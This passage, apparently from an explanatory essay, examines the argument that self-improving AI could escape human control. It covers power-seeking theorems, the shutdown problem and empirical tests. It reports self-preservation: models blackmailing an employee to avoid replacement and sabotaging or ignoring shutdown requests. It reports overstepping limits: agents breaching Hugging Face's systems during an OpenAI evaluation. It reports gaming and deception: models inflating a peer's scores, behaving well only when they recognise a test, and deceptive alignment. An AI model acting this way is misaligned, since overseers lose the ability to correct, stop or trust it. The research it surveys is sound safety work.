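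Small practical difficulties can also delay automation. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI asked an agent to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. It did part of the job but had serious trouble with the footnotes. He gave it a 10 per cent chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026, and 50 per cent by mid-2028.

### The record of past predictions

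People have predicted human-level machines too early for as long as the field has existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Good's guess that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was also wrong. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Epoch's results from November 2026 make it hard to argue that this had happened even by then.

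Forecasts of stagnation have also failed, sometimes within months. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall". In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI to solve about 13 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but a Google model solved 50 per cent. In 2025 Erdil said AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks autonomously. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the danger seriously, expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026.

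Some forecasts got the direction right but the date wrong. Dario Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI could be writing all code within a year. By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at his company, and Alphabet put the share of new code at Google at about half. Amodei was wrong if he meant all code everywhere, but a prediction that people would still write nearly all code in 2026 would have been further off.

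Since about 2020, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and to predict that it would replace whole jobs sooner than it has. This pattern gives some support to forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, where much of the work resembles a test, and less to forecasts that it will automate the rest of the economy immediately afterwards. The evidence for the pattern is a small number of well-known predictions, and people tend to remember the most embarrassing ones.

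Outsiders may also be late to notice a change. In 2025, most of the researchers Transformer interviewed believed companies' best internal models were at most one release ahead of their public ones. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training since July, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

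## What loss of control means, and the argument that it would happen

Rapid self-improvement would be much less dangerous if people could still redirect the AI or switch it off. Premise 3 of the argument is that they could not, because the AI's aims would differ from ours and it would resist correction. People use "loss of control" for anything from a coding agent ignoring instructions to human extinction, so disagreement about this premise often begins with what the term means.

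### Definitions and degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Under that wording, people could count as having lost control merely because they hadn't yet thought of a way to regain it.

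The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control much more broadly. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the code covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that a literal reading would include things that already happen. For example, one coding agent deleted a company's database although its user had told it not to change anything. The user couldn't reliably direct the agent but easily regained control. Whether anyone has ever lost control of an AI therefore depends on the definition used.

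Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | An agent buys something without asking |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, with no recovery | Human extinction |

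The team reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and could estimate the cost of 12. For comparison, it took a lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four ended in extinction. None fell below the boundary, so the team concluded that researchers who write about loss of control don't mean an agent's everyday mistakes.

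The team wanted to measure how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to stop, but it used the same cost estimate for both. The scheme therefore can't distinguish a disaster that ends by itself within an hour from an equally expensive one that nobody can end. It also has no obvious place for a permanent loss of control that, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes, could leave humanity powerless indefinitely without killing everyone. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observes that an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be a catastrophe. For example, a program that kept copying itself around the internet might be impossible to remove but do no harm beyond wasting electricity.

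According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a loss of control would require an AI with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The report judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities. They would have to hide their behaviour, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to stop them, doing all of this together and outside the laboratory. One reason for this judgement, that agents reliably fail at longer tasks, has since become weaker, because in one test reported later an AI worked on a programming project for 19 days without help.

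In September the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that all three conditions had come together in a real incident at OpenAI (press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). People stopped that incident, so it does not meet the stricter definition. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is.

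### Active and passive loss, and some hard cases

In an active loss of control, an AI undermines the people trying to oversee it. In a passive loss, people rely on AI so heavily that they stop supervising it or can no longer follow what it does. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a small example of how passive loss begins. A judge is deciding whether to grant bail, and a program labels the defendant "high-risk". The judge has the authority to disagree but may never use it. On the largest scale, passive loss becomes gradual disempowerment.

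Computer worms show that software can escape control without any intelligence. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended. It is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris couldn't stop it, but administrators removed it within days. NotPetya, a worm that Russian military hackers released in 2017, spread far beyond its targets and did about $10 billion of damage. Judged only by its cost, it would count as a bounded loss of control. But neither worm could change its approach when people worked out how to block it. An AI that could do so would be much harder to remove, which is the main difference between active loss and an ordinary software disaster.

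The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 fits neither category well. Automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9 per cent on the day, then regained most of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes. Each firm could switch off its own program, but no one controlled what all the programs did together. None of the programs resisted control, and people were still watching, but events moved too fast for them. A five-second automatic pause in one important market helped to end the fall. Regaining control took little effort because the exchange had installed the pause beforehand. In a badly prepared system, the same failure could be a disaster rather than a minor accident.

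The hardest case is an AI that nobody dares switch off. Suppose a hospital network depends on an AI and no longer has the staff to do the AI's work by hand. The off switch works and the AI doesn't resist, but using the switch would kill patients, so the operators themselves would keep the AI running. If engineers can still correct the AI while it runs, they have lost one way of controlling it but still have control. If every correction risks a shutdown, they have probably lost control altogether. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened.

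### How training could produce the wrong aim

The argument that an AI would actively resist control has four steps:

1. Training rewards what a system does, whatever its developers intended.
2. The system may learn an aim that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations.
3. Most aims make resources and continued operation useful.
4. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore have reason to avoid correction.

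There is good evidence for steps 1 and 2 in simple systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the argument, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points because they assumed that scoring more points would mean winning, but it steered in circles and kept collecting points instead of winning. People can make the same mistake when they judge an AI system's answers. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right but no better at being right.

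An AI can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still run and jump well but used those skills to reach the wrong target, so misalignment is different from incompetence. The UN panel's brief, as quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, says that better planning doesn't correct a misaligned goal and can make the unwanted behaviour worse.

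The coin agent, however, had no information about its researchers, so it had no reason to resist them. To get from step 2 to step 4, a system has to plan ahead, understand that people might change it or switch it off, and choose its actions partly to prevent this.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so even a very clever system need not notice that its aim is foolish and drop it. The thesis treats intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine which ends a system has. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, which would include the ability to examine its own goals. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history threatened millions and never examined their goals in this way.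 But they add that the thesis is only about what is possible. An AI's actual aims will depend on its training data, its developers and the limits of the technology.

### Instrumental goals and the power-seeking theorems

Step 3 comes from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, who argued in 2008 that unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals help with many final goals in many situations. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only aim is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire assistants or rent computers, so it would have a reason to get money even though it doesn't value money for its own sake.

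Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and receives a reward for each. Suppose it can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states. In six of them, the off state has the highest reward. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. If there were 99 states other than off, instead of three, the share would be 99 per cent.

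The theorem covers more complicated environments. Roughly, if one choice keeps open every option that another does and more, then for any reward function, the choice with more options is optimal in at least half of the possible rearrangements of that function's rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters for a small example. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extended the result to many decision-makers that choose imperfectly.

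The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on giving every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas training makes some far more likely than others. In the same way, most arrangements of letters are nonsense, but most books make sense because writers don't choose letters at random. "Power" here also means only the ability to reach many different states, and an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anyone. Pac-Man, for example, keeps his options open by staying alive, which takes nothing from anyone else.

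In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to take training into account in an argument that Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave perfectly in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, we can swap its reward for being off with its reward for some other state that the agent could keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, but it makes a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown. When there are many such states, nearly all the possible reward functions favour staying on.

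Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Under that assumption, an AI that had learned not to steal ordinary snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino one, because it had never seen one in training. Neural networks instead learn general features such as "theft" and apply them to new cases. This objection to the theorem is convincing, but it doesn't show that the AI will learn the right features. The coin agent also applied what it had learned to a new case, but it had learned about a location when its developers wanted it to learn about coins.

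### Whether real systems fit the argument

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence with decision theory. He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and found that it would tend to keep its options open, preserve its desires and leave less to chance. But he found no general tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the case for catastrophe was weak at best. Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's calculation has the same limitation as some of the arguments he criticises, because no developer will choose an AI's desires at random. His result is a good reason to consider each instrumental goal separately, but a weaker reason to expect that an AI with particular aims would have no use for money or computers.

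Thorstad points out that an AI will probably have many aims at once. Staying switched on may help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so predicting what the AI will do requires knowing how much weight it gives each aim. He adds that a global catastrophe would itself thwart most aims. An AI that wanted to please its customers, for example, could not do so if it had none left. This argument is weaker for the theorem-proving AI if it could run its own power stations, but doing that would require far greater abilities.

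Instrumental reasoning can favour obedience. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of escaping correction, and its developers will retrain it when it fails, open resistance is a poor way to achieve almost any goal. A misaligned AI would do better to behave well and wait, which researchers call deceptive alignment. This is the most troubling part of the argument, and it makes the argument hard to refute, because a misaligned AI that was waiting would look the same from outside as a well-behaved one with good aims. Good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of good aims, and researchers would need other evidence, such as tests in which the AI believes nobody is watching or readings of its internal activity.

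Another objection is that AI systems may not pursue goals in the way the argument requires. A language model fresh from pretraining continues text. It can write as a saint or a murderer and has no obvious aim of its own beyond the text. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, none of which has goals of the kind the argument requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that systems with goals will be better at complicated work. Developers may therefore build goals in on purpose, or training on hard tasks may produce them by accident.

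Some theorists have tried to prove that any sufficiently advanced AI must act as though it were maximising a single score. Their "coherence arguments" begin with the observation that anyone with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. An advanced AI would presumably avoid such losses, so its preferences should be consistent enough to express as a score to maximise. But Bales and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have separately argued that an AI could avoid being exploited without having such preferences.

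By 2026 many AI agents pursue tasks over long periods, so the claim that language models have no goals at all is hard to defend. The claim that they need not maximise anything is much easier to defend. An agent that has to book a flight has some reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, but no reason to seize a power grid. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI with a large, open-ended aim, such as making a company as profitable as possible or producing ever better AI systems.

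### The shutdown problem

Even an AI with an ordinary aim could be hard to switch off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" AI as one that lets its programmers change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. They found that these properties were difficult to build into an AI that maximises a score.

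Suppose an AI gives a value of 10 to staying on and 4 to shutting down, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the off button. Leaving the button alone gives it an average of 7, while disabling the button gives it 10. Its developers could make shutdown more attractive, but if they raised its value to 12, the AI would do best by pressing the button itself. If they raised it to exactly 10, the AI would have no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working. It would let the button break if repairs took any effort, and it might design a successor without one.

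Thornley (2024) proved a more general result in *The Shutdown Problem*. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns agents that have consistent preferences, plan by predicting their own later choices, and don't care for its own sake whether they have tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. Thornley also shows that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares about distant results will sacrifice more now to influence the button later. A useful agent often has to care about distant results.

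Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the person who asks for the shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked. An urgent request is also evidence that something is badly wrong, and an AI that cared about the results would take this into account. Thorstad accepts that developers may never build an AI that always does what they want. But he thinks disobedience of the kind he often sees in his dog is very different from causing a catastrophe after people have emphatically said to stop.

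With this reply, the dispute becomes about how good alignment has to be. If rough alignment is enough to make an AI obey an emergency stop, the theorem describes agents that nobody is likely to build. If an AI's concern for people could fail in the same unusual situations where they would need to stop it, the theorem describes a real danger. The answer depends on how training generalises, which neither the theorem nor the example of the dog can show.

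### Designing an AI that accepts shutdown

One proposal is to make the AI uncertain about what people want. In the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, an AI can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the AI estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and will stop a bad plan, letting them decide has an expected value of 6. The AI therefore has a good reason not to disable its off switch.

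The advantage can disappear if the AI is confident and the person makes mistakes. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that the plan is good, carrying it out is worth 7, but letting the person decide is worth only 4.5 if they would wrongly stop half of all good plans. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines games in which the AI and the person each know things that the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less, so better communication doesn't always solve the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks for conditions under which blocking a shutdown would always be the worse choice for the AI. Its "non-Archimedean" utilities can rank one thing so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for losing the first. An AI could, for instance, rank obeying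 a shutdown instruction above any amount of progress on its task.

Another proposal, from Thornley, is an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would want to do as well as possible in either a two-hour run or a five-hour run but would not prefer one run to the other, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown to gain time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way. The agents collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had and chose almost at random between shorter and longer runs.

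Thorstad argues that agents made safe in this way would perform much worse. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent would choose the long run every time, but a neutral agent would choose each half the time and average 50.5. With ten possible lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, it would collect about a tenth of what was available. A real agent might fail to prevent a fault that was about to shut it down, even when its owner wanted it to keep working. Developers might accept this loss of performance for a few very powerful systems, but competition would tempt them to avoid it. The experiments show that training can produce such neutrality in a simple game, but not whether it would survive in a language model that does many kinds of work.

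### The undecidability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that the problem of containing a superintelligence has no complete solution, because no program could reliably tell in advance, for every AI, whether it would harm people. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

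A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program stops, a problem that Turing proved unsolvable. For any program P, someone could build a new program that first runs P in a harmless, sealed-off simulation and then, if P ever stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people only if P stops, so checking it for harm would determine whether P stops.

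The proof is correct, but it isn't specific to superintelligence. It applies equally to a checker for spreadsheets, and people use spreadsheets anyway. A result about all possible programs does not settle what can be proved about a particular one. No method can work out, for every program, whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program which prints "hello" once will stop. Engineers already prove useful properties of some real programs by writing them in a form that makes proof possible. The theorem also allows a cautious checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe, though such a checker would reject many harmless programs.

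The proof is also about prediction, which control doesn't always require. If a company cuts the power to a program after an hour, the program stops, whatever it would have done later. The theory of computation can't settle whether the company could do this to a very capable AI, because that depends on practical facts about copies, networks and people.

Still, no one can currently prove that a large neural network is safe. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the UN panel's preliminary assessment in July 2026 found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This finding is about current methods, so further research could change it. It is more worrying than the theorem because it concerns the systems that companies use.

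### What self-improvement adds

Self-improvement could make misalignment worse by passing it from one generation of models to the next. Whether the misalignment would grow depends on how much of it each generation inherits. For example, if every new model added one unit of misalignment and inherited half of its predecessor's, the total would never exceed 2. If it inherited 110 per cent instead, because the older model's mistakes distorted the newer one's training, the tenth generation would have about 16 units and the total would keep growing. Safety work therefore has to remove faults faster than the process adds and magnifies them. Nobody has measured the inherited share, and it may not be constant. It could fall if AI systems became good at safety research, or rise if people found it harder to check the work.

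People might also keep formal control of the process without understanding it. Conitzer imagines a laboratory where AI does all the work and humans only approve each step. If experienced judges already defer to a simple program, he doubts researchers would overrule a superhuman AI that argued an even more capable successor was safe. The process would formally pass every check, and the loss of control would be passive until something went wrong.

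How much people could still understand depends on what kind of AI the process produces. Conitzer distinguishes between a much stronger version of today's mostly digital AI, an AI that acts directly in the physical world but reasons in ways we can follow, and an AI whose concepts we can't understand. Asking people to supervise the last kind might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. In October 2026, he and other researchers tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. Their suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions differed so much because the researchers had different outcomes in mind.

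Some developers hope to solve this by having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes the help but considers full automation almost a contradiction in terms, because the AI that takes over the research would be the last one people aligned, and they would have no later chance to correct a mistake. His objection is strongest if people hand over everything at once, and much weaker if they use AI systems as assistants, check the results and keep the power to stop.

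The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself, because it might be no better than people at controlling the goals of a more capable successor. This creates a tension between premises 2 and 3. The harder alignment is, the more reason an AI has to fear its successor, but if alignment is easy enough to reduce that fear, people are also more likely to manage alignment themselves.

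An AI might still risk building a successor with different aims. If its developers were about to replace it anyway, a 30 per cent chance of a successor with the same aims would be better than none. It could also make small changes to its own weights, which would probably preserve its aims better than training a new model from scratch. An AI whose only aim was to complete its present task would have no reason to take successors into account.

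The AI may not be the one that decides whether to start an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues distinguish between an explosion that a misaligned AI starts to gain power and one that people start because they want better AI. Salib's argument gives reason to think the first is less likely. It applies much less to the second, because an AI that objected to building its successor would have to refuse the work or deliberately do it badly. The second is closer to what the laboratories are planning.

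## What tests and incidents show about AI behaviour

According to premise 3, training gives AI systems aims that lead them to resist correction. Theory alone can't settle whether this is true, so researchers have tried to find out by giving models a reason to disobey and recording what they do. In 2025 several models did badly on these tests. The best models of late 2026 rarely fail them, partly because their training has improved and partly, it seems, because they can often detect a test.

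### Anthropic's tests of models facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model working as an agent would harm people to avoid replacement or to achieve its goal. In the best-known test, the model had a goal, such as serving American interests, and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an employee called Kyle was about to decommission the model and was having an affair. In other tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

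Models from many developers misbehaved. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public summary of its later research. The full account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 failed 22 per cent of the time on average across the three kinds of test.

The models' written reasoning often matched the theory of instrumental goals. One model wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve American interests afterwards. So a model can work out that staying switched on is useful and act on that conclusion. But people had given it the goal of serving American interests, so the test doesn't show that models acquire such goals in training.

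Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. That is less sinister than a survival instinct, but an agent that mistook a real situation for fiction could still threaten someone.

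The behaviour also depends heavily on how strongly the prompt stresses a goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) varied the goal and the pressure on the model separately. When four older models had an explicit long-term goal, they schemed (secretly pursued aims their users had not authorised) in 74 to 81 per cent of runs. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that found almost no sabotage for self-preservation when the prompt did not emphasise the goal. The DeepMind team added that businesses almost never use such emphatic prompts. This is reassuring about ordinary office work, but less so about an automated AI laboratory, whose agents would need ambitious long-term goals.

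### The shutdown tests and the dispute over instructions

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested whether AI models would let someone switch them off. It gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow one.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team reran a version of the test and argued that the instructions were to blame. The model had two orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and nobody had told it which mattered more. The team changed the instructions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each version:

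| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure looks worse than it is, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Many of the failures were attempts to hand in the answers early or save the work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

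Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with a different result. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that one prompt said allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Stricter wording reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade concluded that ambiguous instructions couldn't fully explain the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's own.

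Palisade's prompt has little ambiguity, so Grok 4's result is a real failure to obey, but the reason for it is less clear. Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. In the version with an advance warning, this happened in 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply. A model that treats the task as a possible puzzle may break an instruction in an attempt to solve it.

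In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader objected that clearer instructions only cover up the problem. The reader argued that the model still works out that shutdown would stop it reaching its goal and only gives explicit orders priority for now, and that developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter replied that trying to finish the present task explains all the results and is very different from a general drive to survive. The reply is right about these tests, but premise 3 requires only a large enough task to finish, not a general drive to survive.

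### How newer models respond to being stopped

The best evidence on recent models comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, making 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request really came from their operator. With this check available, they failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on any set.

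In smaller experiments, the team removed the signature check. It also hid fake stop requests in files the models were reading, which a good agent should ignore. The results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, show how the two problems are related:

| Model | Failed to stop, could check | Failed to stop, could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
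| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests to stop when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most fake requests as well as genuine ones, so a stranger could easily interrupt its work.

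In the recorded sessions of real developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In some of these cases, the model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the command for postponing. In others, it put the task first. Kimi K3, told to stop because its budget was running out, wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" before that happened. This narrow kind of resistance, in which a model tries to finish its present task, occurs even when the instruction is clear and the sender is known.

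Models sometimes protect each other too. Kahn reports that computer scientists at two University of California campuses asked seven models to assess another model's work or manage its files, in situations where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the seven models to prevent the shutdown or stressed the importance of a goal. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its scores. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused the task.

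This behaviour is hard to explain as a means to some other goal, because saving another AI didn't help with the assigned work. The researchers suggest role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, or a real preference for preserving other AIs. The fictional company in the scenarios was called OpenBrain, the same name as the company in *AI 2027*, so some models may have recognised a story about AI escaping human control. Whatever the cause, if this happened in practice, it would be a serious problem for a developer that relies on one AI to report another's faults.

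### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, agents in one of its internal evaluations acted outside their task and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some experts see this as early evidence of AI escaping control, and others as evidence of poor security at OpenAI.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence. But an expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said the AI had not gone "rogue", because people had decided to switch off specific safeguards and it had followed its instructions. Scribner notes that independent security researchers also broke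 into OpenAI that July, with help from Claude, which some in the industry take as further evidence that the company's defences were weak.

Both readings can be true, and Live Science concludes that the incident showed considerable autonomy as well as failed security. Weak security explains how the agents could leave the evaluation, but not why they went beyond their task. The agents were working on cybersecurity problems that people had set, so the incident is poor evidence that they had long-term aims of their own. It is much stronger evidence that capable agents may cross a boundary to complete an assignment, and that a company can fail to stop them immediately. Better security would have prevented the damage, but a developer would still want agents that stay within their task when security fails.

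### Whether better behaviour carries over

After the blackmail tests, Anthropic had to find out whether good behaviour learned in one setting would carry over to others, since nobody can train a model on every situation. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests. Its failure rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

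They got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In these conversations the model had no tools and nobody was threatening to replace it. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Before the answers were used for training, Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. Without that step, the failure rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

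This is good evidence that alignment training can teach a model more than how to pass particular tests, but the same research also shows how it can fail to do so. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, the model almost stopped blackmailing people. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

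Other results are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training, which substantially reduced failures on Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a similar approach, using Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned and misaligned AI, made little difference. The documents about misaligned AI made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests, models trained on the two sets of documents scored about the same.

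Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which show that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Those experiments used smaller models from one company and tested only fairly obvious wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that the same training would work for subtler faults, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect it to stop models from learning to cheat when other parts of their training reward cheating.

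A good score can also mean that a model recognised the test. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But when it released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results from those tests because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be perfectly aligned but had realised when it was in a test.

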